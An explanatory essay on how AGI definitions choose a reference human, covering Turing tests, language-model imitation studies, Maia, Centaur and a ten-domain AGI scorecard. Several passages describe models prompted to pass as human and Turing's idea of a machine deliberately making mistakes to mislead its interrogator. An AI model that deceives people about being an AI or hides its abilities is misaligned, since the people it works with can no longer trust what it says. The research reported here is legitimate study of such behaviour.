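# Which human is meant by "human-like" and "human-level" in discussions of artificial general intelligence

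## What "human-like" and "human-level" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad competence comparable to a human's. Researchers, companies and forecasters disagree about how broad that competence must be and which human it must match.

The choice of human can by itself decide whether a system counts as human-level. Suppose an AI system scores 70 out of 100 on a test of tax law. It is above human level compared with ordinary adults, who average 50, at human level compared with working tax accountants, who average 70, and well below human level compared with the best accountant in the country, who scores 95.

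The *reference human* is the person or group, real or imagined, whose performance serves as the standard. The *human baseline* is the score that actual people get on the test. In the example, the reference human changes from an ordinary adult to an accountant to the best accountant, and the baseline rises from 50 to 70 to 95.

### Where the term AGI comes from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland about how new technologies might set off an arms race. Gubrud meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a factory, flying an airplane or planning a battle. These systems did not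 have to resemble the brain or be conscious. Gubrud also doubted that machines would stop at the human level, because a copy of human intelligence that never tired or took a break would already outdo a person.

The term became popular through a separate proposal by Shane Legg. Ben Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in 2002 or so, he and Cassio Pennachin, both AI researchers, needed a title for a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, and Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the proposal to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper.

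Burnell and colleagues also quote the book's definition, which does not mention humans. It covers systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. Goertzel still holds that view. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told Musser for the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Musser also separates breadth from level, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

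Most current definitions nonetheless refer to humans again. *AGI*, a short survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives the common definition as a system with at least "human-level capabilities" in nearly all cognitive tasks. METR itself uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work "at an expert level". If "human-level" means the level of an ordinary adult, a system could meet the common definition and still fall far short of METR's, because an ordinary adult is not an expert in most kinds of work.

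### Process, behaviour and attainment

Many writers use "human-like" and "human-level" interchangeably. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) calls a system human-like if it thinks the way humans do and human-level if it thinks as well as they do, and neither implies the other. But "human-like" is ambiguous, because a system can resemble people in its internal processes or only in its behaviour. The two terms therefore cover three meanings: human-like process, human-like behaviour and human-level attainment.

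Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, has a simple notation for the differences. An agent takes in percepts *P*, goes through internal states *S* and produces actions *A*. A computer *C* resembles a human *H* in structure, by which Wang means the structure of the brain, when all of these match:

$$P_C \approx P_H,\quad S_C \approx S_H,\quad A_C \approx A_H$$

Likeness in behaviour does not require the condition on *S*. Likeness in capability is weaker still, requiring only that at some moment the computer meets a problem similar to one a human has met and produces a similar solution. Most tests of attainment are even looser, since a solution better than the human's also counts.

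Chess shows that a system can reach human-level performance without being human-like. Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any person, searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether a weakened Stockfish plays like a weaker human. They limited 15 versions of the engine to different search depths and counted how often each picked the move a human had played. The stronger versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak players, so the mistakes that a shallow search produces are evidently not the mistakes that people make.

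The same researchers built Maia to produce that behaviour. They took the neural network design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing itself, and trained it on games between people on the website Lichess. They also removed the search through future moves, so the network outputs the move a person would probably play. There were nine Maia models, one for each 100-point band of player ratings from the 1100s to the 1900s, and each band had a test set of roughly 500,000 positions. Each model predicted best near the band it had learned from. A model can succeed at predicting human moves without playing well or thinking as people do. The mean rating on Lichess was 1525, so a perfect copy of a player rated 1100 would usually lose to an average user. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025), which describes a rival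 method, points out that Maia does not explicitly model the cognitive processes behind a player's decision.

CHREST has the process. It is a computer model of how chess players perceive and remember positions, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki it knew patterns of pieces but had no concept of moves, goals or values. It could not play chess at all, well or badly. (The example holds for playing only, since the model does account for experimental data on how people remember positions.)

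Scoring the same as a person is weak evidence that an AI system is human-like. Suppose a person and a system each get 80 of 100 questions right. They may miss the same 20 questions or entirely different ones, in which case they have only 60 right answers in common. The system is at this person's level either way, but in the second case, someone who relied on it to fail where the person fails would be badly wrong.

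Most AGI definitions concern attainment. Burnell and colleagues state that their framework covers what a system can accomplish, not how. Wang's comparison with flight supports separating the two. Flying and flying as a bird does are both legitimate engineering goals, but anyone who confuses them will rule out many good aircraft. Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that a performance-based definition gives engineers no guidance on what to build, and that a test score reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to the material in training. The exposure problem is serious, but it bears more on how to test attainment than on what "human-level" means. Private test questions, which Burnell and colleagues recommend, would address part of it.

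### What "human-level" leaves open

"Human-level" is vague even when it refers only to what a system can do. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines human-level AI as AI that can reproduce everything a human can do, "approximately", and then lists the questions this definition leaves open.

One ambiguity in "human-level" is cost. An AI that can do what a person does but costs ten billion dollars a year is human-level in one sense, but no employer would pay for it. AI Impacts thinks both senses are useful. Human level *at any cost* matters for how people will respond to such a machine, or whether it might seize resources by illicit means. Human level *at human cost* matters for jobs and economic growth.

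The terms are also ambiguous about which human characteristics count. People often require the machine to have the economically valuable skills of a human, and sometimes only a narrower set, such as the skills needed for AI research. Hardly anyone requires it to look human.

It is also unclear what counts as reproducing a skill. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser while giving slightly worse haircuts at a very low price. If this AI is not human-level, then machines could replace all human workers without reaching human level. If it is, the line is hard to draw. Buyers preferring the machine's product can't be enough, because many existing machines would already qualify.

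Definitions also differ in how much of what humans do a machine must reproduce. Some customers will always prefer a human waiter, so a definition that required AI to win over all of them would be stricter than most people intend. Finally, definitions differ in whether the system must already have been built and be available to others in some quantity at some price.

AI Impacts also warns that the first "human-level" system would in practice be superhuman. Machines acquire some abilities more easily than others, so a machine that has to match humans at *every* skill will be much better than them at many skills by the time it catches up on the last. The definition could be relaxed to "competitive with a human", which allows a *jagged profile*, with some abilities far above the human level and others far below it. AI Impacts finds this hard to define usefully, because a company may pay more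 for a microscope than for a worker, yet nobody would call a microscope human-level AI. It keeps the strict definition and cautions that the predicted effects of human-level AI may arrive before any machine meets it.

### Four decisions in every human benchmark

The AI Impacts list leaves out the question of which human is meant. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes that question central, arguing that people differ by individual, culture, upbringing, education and access to tools, so "human-level" has no well-defined reference point and is a sociological comparison, not a definition. This is true of the phrase on its own, but a specific benchmark can still be exact if its makers settle four things.

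Researchers who compare AI with humans have to choose which humans to use. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, arguing that real-world tasks call for abilities that mature in adulthood and usually develop through schooling. In practice, the choice is often less careful. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticises samples that are simply "easy to get", such as graduate students and collaborators. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends that researchers name the population they compare with, because psychology relies too heavily on participants from rich, educated, industrialised democracies. In a chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), "human baseline" means generalist physicians for medical diagnosis and experts for graduate-level science.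 For office tasks and household chores, it is set at 100% because the test designers chose tasks that people routinely do. A note on the chart warns against comparing scores across rows.

Anyone comparing an AI system with humans also has to choose a statistic. Suppose five adults score 20, 40, 50, 60 and 95 on a test. Their mean is 53, their median (the middle score) is 50 and their best score is 95. An AI system that scores 52 is above the median, below the mean and far below the best. It is also at the 60th percentile of this group because it beats three of the five adults. A percentile is the share of a stated group that a performance equals or beats. Burnell and colleagues use percentiles and single out the median and the 99th percentile as informative thresholds. They are wary of the maximum because its uncertainty is hard to quantify. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting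 tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for reports to give the number of human participants and briefly justify any unusual summary statistic.

Human scores also depend on the test conditions, including how much time people get, which tools they may use, whether they have trained for the test and what they earn for doing well. The accountants who average 70 from memory might average 90 with a day to work and the tax code to consult, and the AI system that scored 70 would then drop from human level to well below it. The physicians in the *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* chart worked without a search engine, which is not how most doctors practise. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions, response format and external tools. But they also want to test an AI system together with whatever tools its makers have built in, and they concede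 that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A practised participant with money at stake will also probably outscore a bored volunteer. Disclosing the conditions helps, and *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only to those that both state human performance and explain how they obtained it.

The last decision is whether one person must meet the standard on every task or different people can set it for different tasks. If an accountant sets the baseline in tax law and a translator sets it in French, a system must equal both, though perhaps no single human does. Such a standard describes a *composite human*. Burnell and colleagues score ten mental faculties separately, and the people near the top in memory may not be the same people who are near the top in reasoning.

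Writers on AGI set different standards depending on which human, if any, they compare the machine with. Some want a machine whose behaviour a judge cannot tell from a person's, as in the Turing test. Others compare it with an ordinary adult, a skilled professional in each line of work or, more demandingly, the best human in each field. Another standard is the *idealised human*, a person imagined without some real limits such as fatigue, bias or inattention. Some researchers would report where a system falls within the whole population's range of results instead of using a single reference human. Others would define general intelligence without a human benchmark.

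## Human-like as indistinguishable from a person

People cannot observe one another's thoughts, so they judge each other's intelligence by what they say and do. The oldest standard for machine intelligence applies the same rule to computers. It holds that if nobody can tell a machine's behaviour from a person's, there is as much reason to call the machine intelligent as the person. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) argues that everyone already uses some form of this test on everyone else. Anyone who demands further evidence from a machine, such as proof of an inner life, should explain why they don't demand it from other people.

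The argument gives a reason to call a machine intelligent if it passes for a person, but not to call it unintelligent if it fails, because an intelligent machine might behave unlike any person.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

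In the first version of Turing's test, the human baseline is how often a man succeeds in passing for a woman. Suppose interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 30 of 100 games. A machine that takes the man's place and also fools them in 30 of 100 games has matched him, even though they identified it correctly in the other 70. Later in the paper, Turing has a man take the woman's part. Researchers now usually run a simpler version, in which a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. This version has no human impersonator to set a baseline, so the usual pass mark is 50%, the rate at which an interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine as the human.

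Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular individuals, points out that this figure belongs to a prediction about machines around the year 2000 and is separate from the criterion. People often treat it as the pass mark anyway, so that a machine passes by fooling 30% of judges.

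Turing admitted that the game puts machines at a disadvantage. A computer pretending to be a man would give itself away by its fast, accurate arithmetic, just as a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow, inaccurate arithmetic. Turing's solution was for the machine to "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721, but Turing does not comment on the error.

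To pass as a person, a machine therefore has to hide superhuman abilities such as instant addition, and pretend to know no more than a person would. It also has to copy human mistakes, even though some writers regard these as departures from what a person is in principle able to do. Turing called the objection that machines might think very differently from people "a very strong one", but replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does learn to play the imitation game well.

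### Whom the machine imitates

A machine imitating a human has to pass for someone of a particular age, education and native language, and the choice affects how hard the task is.

In 2014, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading organised a Turing test contest at the Royal Society in London. The makers of one entry, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language. This gave judges a reason to excuse odd grammar and patchy knowledge that would have made them suspicious of an adult. The chatbot fooled about a third of the judges, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test, using the 30% threshold that people derive from Turing's forecast. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, called the publicity "preposterous" because the results were not significantly different from those of earlier contests.

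The target can also be as narrow as one named individual, and then a fluent imitation of a typical person will not fool a judge who knows that individual well. The target doesn't even have to be human. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), one language model tries to convince another that they are the same type of model. The imitator may first question a fresh copy of its target without limit. The rules are close to Turing's, but the winning machine passes for another model rather than a person.

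### Language models in the three-party game

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego have run the best-known tests of language models. They began with a two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to one partner for five minutes and decides whether it is human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) report that interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 human 54% of the time, which they count as a pass, and judged real people human 67% of the time. Whether GPT-4 passed therefore depends on whether the standard is 50%, the rate expected from guessing, or the rate for real people.

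The three-party game avoids this ambiguity by making interrogators compare a person and a machine directly. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that interrogators in earlier three-party tests had caught older language models more than 90% of the time. The new study, first released in 2025, had 126 psychology undergraduates (mean age 21) and 158 people from the online research platform Prolific (mean age 39). Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with the human and machine witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes and then chose the one who seemed human.

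The researchers tested the models with two sets of instructions. In the minimal version, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it some background, such as recent news. In the other version, they added the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could identify a weak machine. The table shows the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

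| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's rate. Without it, the model fell clearly short of 50%, but interrogators identified it correctly in only 64% of games, which would have fulfilled Turing's forecast.

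Jones and Bergen don't think the persona undermines the result, because every AI system needs some instructions and a language model without any would simply admit to being an AI. This is a fair defence of the claim that the machine can pass, but the researchers, not the model, worked out which human to imitate. They chose the persona after trying five prompts and seven models. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that requires.

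The 73% figure is also odd evidence of indistinguishability, because an interrogator who knew about it could reverse every verdict and find the real person 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge the problem and answer that people also differ in how human they seem, so one real person would often beat another. On that view, seeming human is a skill, like writing poetry, and GPT-4.5 was better at it than most of the people it was compared with. Jones and Bergen add that the people might have done as well if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

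LLaMa's 45% among undergraduates was not significantly below chance, but it comes from only 108 games. A model with a true rate of 40% could easily have got the same score.

The finding held up in longer conversations. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and a fixed 15 minutes per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, compared with 56% for LLaMa and 17% for ELIZA. The results might still be different if interrogators had an hour to ask questions or were rewarded for answering correctly.

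### The judge as a second human standard

Such a test depends on a second person, the judge. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how closely a witness matches the judge's internal model of a person, or how far it departs from the judge's idea of an AI. Some judges took ELIZA for a human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when their reasons concerned how a witness handled questions or what it didn't know. A judge from 1950 would have expected a machine to be good at arithmetic and bad at conversation, and might have chosen differently after reading the same transcripts.

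Judges also differ in what they can check. The undergraduates identified the machines more often than the Prolific participants did, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus lunch spots. Turing refers to an "average interrogator" but never says which group's average he means.

In 2003, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed a version of the Turing test in which the machine competes with a leading specialist in a field such as medicine or engineering. Another specialist in the same field questions them both and tries to tell which is which. The judge has to be an expert because a layperson can't distinguish a correct diagnosis from a plausible one. This version comes much closer to measuring attainment, because small talk and slang no longer help. But a machine can still fail for being too good, since a competent judge will immediately spot one that solves in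 seconds a problem that would take the specialist a week.

AI systems can be judges too, with poor results so far. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which seven language models from around mid-2025 each put up to ten questions to a hidden partner. They recognised humans correctly in 123 of 140 tests, but caught only 3 of 49 AI partners with minimal instructions and none with a detailed persona. They said "human" to 88% of the humans and 94% of the minimally instructed machines, so their high score on humans is not evidence that they could tell the two apart.

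### French's objection

The psychologist Robert French thinks the game measures the wrong thing even with a perfect judge. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there cannot define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on their radar screens. Aeroplanes, helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail this test. Anything that passes can fly, but the test measures whether it flies like a local seagull.

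French accepts that any machine that passed Turing's test would be intelligent, but he argues that only something that had lived a human life could pass. This is because a good interrogator would ask what he calls *subcognitive* questions, which reveal unconscious associations between ideas. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". An interrogator could measure this effect in a sample of people before the test, set both candidates the same task, and identify the human as the candidate whose reaction times are closer to the sample's average.

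A critic might call reaction times unfair because they seem to have little to do with intelligence, so French then offers questions that look more ordinary. How plausible, from 0 to 10, is "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear? How good are dry leaves as hiding places? Most people from the same culture find "Flugblogs" awful and "Flugly" rather sweet, because of the words the names bring to mind. A machine can't look up the answers, and there are endless new names to ask about. French argues that no rule could ban such questions, because ordinary questions depend on the same associations. He concludes that the test guarantees "not \[...\] intelligence but \[...\] culturally-oriented human intelligence".

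He also spells out an assumption he finds in Turing's paper, that the judge, the human witness and the people in the sample all come from one culture and the machine has to pass as a member of it. By this standard, an intelligent person from another country could fail to count as human.

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a program with no body could answer such questions using statistics about how words occur together in text. His program searched 350 million web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (2001) reports that the program failed even on simple examples, because it took no account of context or of how the concepts were related.

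Language models have since given Turney's side much better evidence. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the *least* effective ways to catch a machine, probably because the training data contain so much writing about experiences such as love and the wind on one's face. This counts heavily against French's claim that a machine must have lived as people do to pass as human. It doesn't refute him completely, because most of these interrogators were making small talk. French's interrogator would bring fifty to a hundred rating questions and the average answers of a sample of people, and could detect small, consistent differences that nobody would notice in a chat. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to French's test. Its 72,191 tests cover word association, colour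 estimation and four other tasks, and the results show that the gap between humans and AI is narrowing.

French's point about what the test measures holds either way. A model that rated "Flugly" as English speakers do would show that it knew their associations, which it could have learned from text. But a very capable system could lack those associations and still do science. Harnad doubts that handling symbols, however well, is enough for having a mind, and so wanted a harder test. French replied in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) that the typed version is already "too hard and too anthropocentric" to be a reasonable test of general machine intelligence.

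### Models trained to reproduce human choices

A model can also imitate people without being meant to deceive anyone. Maia does this for chess by predicting players' moves. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) attempted it for human decisions across psychology, and *Nature* published a later version in 2025. They further trained one of Meta's Llama language models on the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from a plain-English description of the experiment and what the participant has done so far.

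The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had excluded from training. It predicted these people's choices better than existing cognitive models did, most of which psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure.

Like Maia, Centaur has to predict bad choices as well as good ones. If most participants chase their losses in a gambling task, a model that always makes the profitable choice will predict their choices poorly. High predictive accuracy is therefore evidence that Centaur's behaviour is human-like, but not that it is human-level.

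Critics doubt that Centaur explains human thought. *Centaur: A model without a theory* is one critique, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) concerns the limits of prediction as explanation in cognitive science. Good predictions on new tasks make it less likely that a model has merely memorised the old ones, but they don't show that it reaches its answers by the same process as people.

Centaur resembles volunteers in psychology experiments, but a model can predict a group's choices well without behaving like any one person in it. Suppose 70 of 100 people always choose a safe payment and the other 30 always gamble. For someone in this group whose choices are unknown, the best forecast is a 70% chance of the safe payment. A machine that chose afresh with those odds in each of ten rounds would match the group's average, but it would usually switch back and forth, which none of the 100 people do. Centaur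 has only group data to use for a participant's first choice, but it can reduce this problem later by using that participant's earlier choices, so its predictions become more personal as the experiment goes on.

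## The ordinary adult as the benchmark

People are the only agreed examples of general intelligence. Nobody doubts that a bus driver or a shop assistant has it, though most of them could not compose a symphony or prove a new theorem. A definition of AGI that these people would fail must be about something other than general intelligence. This is the main argument for comparing machines with an ordinary adult. The machine has to be able to do what this adult can do, but it doesn't have to pass for one, as it would in a Turing test.

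### The exclusion argument

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to a common definition of AGI as a system that can do anything a human can do on a computer. Einstein was a human, so this modest-sounding definition requires the machine to do things that almost nobody can. The post describes an accidental sleight of hand in which people present AGI as the human level, then call it distant because current models fall short of a standard that nearly all humans also fall short of.

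The author would call a system that matches the best humans "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) and use "AGI" for more ordinary abilities, which the author divides into three grades. "Baby AGI" can solve unfamiliar problems well within the human range, even if below average, and the author thinks it already exists. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person but may lack other abilities, such as long-term memory. "Strong AGI" can do everything the average person can do on a computer.

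Shane Legg, who popularised the term AGI, holds a similar view. In 2023 he wrote on social media that some people now wanted to set the bar so high that most humans wouldn't clear it, and that this only showed how much progress AI had made. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the remark to dispute it.

Legg explained his reasoning more fully in a podcast interview, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He calls a system *minimal AGI* if it can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He chose this bar because a system that met only a lower one would still fail at things we expect of people, and many people would fail to meet a much higher one. *Full AGI* covers the whole range of human thought, including inventing new physical theories and composing great music. Legg separates the two because a machine that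 can do what is typical may still lack whatever makes such extraordinary achievements possible. He expects full AGI to follow three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

The exclusion argument limits how high the standard can be, but it doesn't set the standard at the average. If AGI required the median score on a test, about half of all adults would fail. A definition that most people meet must either set the bar below the median on each task or include only tasks that most people can do. In 2023, Legg defined AGI as "better than typical human performance" on virtually all the cognitive tasks that humans can typically do, which is a standard a typical human would not meet. His later definition of minimal AGI drops the requirement to be better than typical, so it fits the argument better.

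A commenter under the LessWrong post takes the opposite view, that a definition of AGI is bad if it *includes* most humans. The commenter argues that all the interesting things humanity does come from people with abilities that most others lack. The commenter adds that people have read for years that AGI might kill everyone, so they will misunderstand anyone who uses the term for a machine with average abilities. The post's author replies that those warnings were mostly about superintelligence.

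The commenter's view has some historical support. Gubrud's original definition covered systems that could replace human intelligence in planning a battle, which an ordinary adult can't do. But this only shows how people have used the term. It doesn't show that ordinary people lack general intelligence, or that a machine with the same abilities would.

### Typical at what?

People who agree on the average human as the benchmark may still disagree about what that human should be able to do. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of AI experts when they expected human-level machine intelligence. They published the results as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, they defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well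 as a typical human".

Taken literally, this standard is very odd, because a typical human can't carry out most professions at all. A machine that couldn't remove an appendix would still meet the standard for surgery. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical surgeon for surgery and a typical accountant for accounting, but then the machine has to match professionals, even though the definition mentions only a typical human.

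Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar comparison in 2023. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* quotes him as saying that AGI is "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker". The words "that you could hire as a coworker" narrow the comparison, because employers don't pick at random from the population and usually want someone with at least some training for the job.

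Another commenter on the LessWrong post suggests defining AGI as a system that can do every computer task as well as the median human *who has had one month of training*. Most people don't know the rules of chess, the commenter notes, but we would still expect an AGI to play at a rating of about 1000. The post's author accepts the idea, with "appropriate training" instead of a month, and adds that the machine may need the same training, since it could not, for example, know an organisation's secret procedures in advance.

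This solves the chess problem without requiring genius, but it makes the standard depend on how long the training lasts. After a month, the median person can play passable chess but can't perform surgery. "Appropriate training" for surgery takes years and produces a professional, and the longer the training, the less the trained person resembles an ordinary adult.

### The calculator objection

Marcus thinks the ordinary adult is too low a standard, and that Legg's definition is like lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, he writes, but he would never buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person, or even the best person, because he expects a calculator to be right every time.

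The reply to Marcus is that a machine's usefulness is separate from its generality. A calculator is much better than any human at arithmetic, but it isn't generally intelligent because it can't do anything else. A person who can't multiply long numbers is a poor substitute for a calculator but is still generally intelligent. Marcus has a good reason not to buy a machine with average abilities, but that machine could still be an AGI.

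Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that beating randomly selected humans isn't very interesting, because employers hire people who specialise in the job. This is a strong reason to prefer a professional standard when predicting what AI will do to the economy, but a much weaker one when judging whether a machine has the same kind of broad ability as people do.

The reply does not answer all of Marcus's objection. He also wants AGI to be reliable, and ordinary people are reliable in ways that are easy to overlook. Someone who has just watched a film can describe it without making up scenes, and someone who knows the rules of a game can usually stick to them. Language models were bad at both when Marcus was writing in 2023. A machine with these faults would fall short of an ordinary adult, so the problem lies in tests too weak to reveal the faults, rather than in the standard. Marcus also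 warns that a system may do well on a test because it has memorised similar questions, in which case beating untrained people would be weak evidence of its abilities.

### The "well-educated adult" in ten domains

Marcus later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI with "a well-educated adult" rather than a genius. To count as AGI, an AI must have at least as wide a range of mental abilities as that adult and be at least as skilled in each. The paper scores AI systems from 0% to 100%, and only 100% counts as AGI.

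The score relies on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over decades from the results of many tests. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Such a group suggests that its tests draw on a shared ability. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and divides those into narrow ones, such as scanning a complicated picture for a route.

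Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the broad abilities and weighted them equally, at 10% each, because nobody knows which abilities matter most in an AI. For example, people who are good at solving unfamiliar puzzles tend to do well on other mental tests, but this may not be true of machines.

The table gives one task or pass mark from each domain, along with the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

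| Domain (10% each) | Example of a task or pass mark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Top grade in two high-school science subjects | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | At least 4 out of 6 on graduate-admission essays | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Over 95% on a set of hard geometry problems | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 90th percentile on visual puzzles for full marks | 0% | 7% |
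| Working memory | 85% on spotting repeats in a stream of images and sounds | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeating a phone number from two days earlier | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Invented answers to under 5% of factual questions | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Over 80% on each of five visual reasoning tests | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Writing down what a speaker says | 0% | 6% |
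| Speed | Drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain consists of narrower abilities worth between 1% and 6%, and the scoring rules vary. For science, a model gets 1% if it is proficient in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and the full 2% if it is proficient in two. Proficiency in chemistry means a 5, the top grade, on the Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American high-school students can take for college credit. For perception, which is worth 4%, a model gets 2% if it is good at one of five tasks, such as recognising objects or captioning images, and the other 2% only if it is good at all five, so improving from one task to four adds nothing to its score.

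Hendrycks and colleagues intend people to do the grading by hand, using the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a good score on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they recommend rewording the questions in case a model has memorised them. This approach makes the definition harder to cheat than a fixed benchmark, but it also means two graders could reasonably give the same model different scores.

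GPT-5's most striking result is its zero for long-term memory storage, given that it got full marks in mathematics. The memory tests take place in a new session, after the model has had up to a week's worth of other experiences, and require it, for example, to recall what a user told it or apply a procedure it learned. A very long prompt can partly make up for the lack of memory, and a search tool can partly make up for unreliable recall of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they make a system look more general than it is.

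Full marks in one domain can't offset a weakness in another, because no domain can contribute more than 10%. But the total can still be misleading, because a system with perfect scores in nine domains and no ability to store memories would get 90% and be unable to learn a job. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend reporting all ten scores and not just the total.

These results are old, so 57% should not be taken as the level of current AI. In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd guesses that the later GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that let it use tools and work in many steps, but doubts that it would reach 100%.

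### Whether "well-educated" still means ordinary

The pass marks often require much more than the decent schooling that "well-educated adult" suggests. A 5 on an AP exam usually puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher among test-takers, who have already chosen to study the subject at an advanced level. Full marks in mathematics require solving competition problems and doing multivariable calculus.

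Raven's matrices, the puzzles used to test inductive reasoning, show the gap most clearly. The test-taker works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes and finds the missing piece. Hendrycks and colleagues give the puzzles once as pictures and once in words, for up to 2% each. On each version, a model gets 0% if it is below the 50th percentile of a human population, 1% if it is between the 50th and the 90th, and 2% if it is higher. If people took both versions and ranked the same on each, half of them would get 0% out of 4%, four in ten would get 2%, and only the top tenth would get the full 4%.

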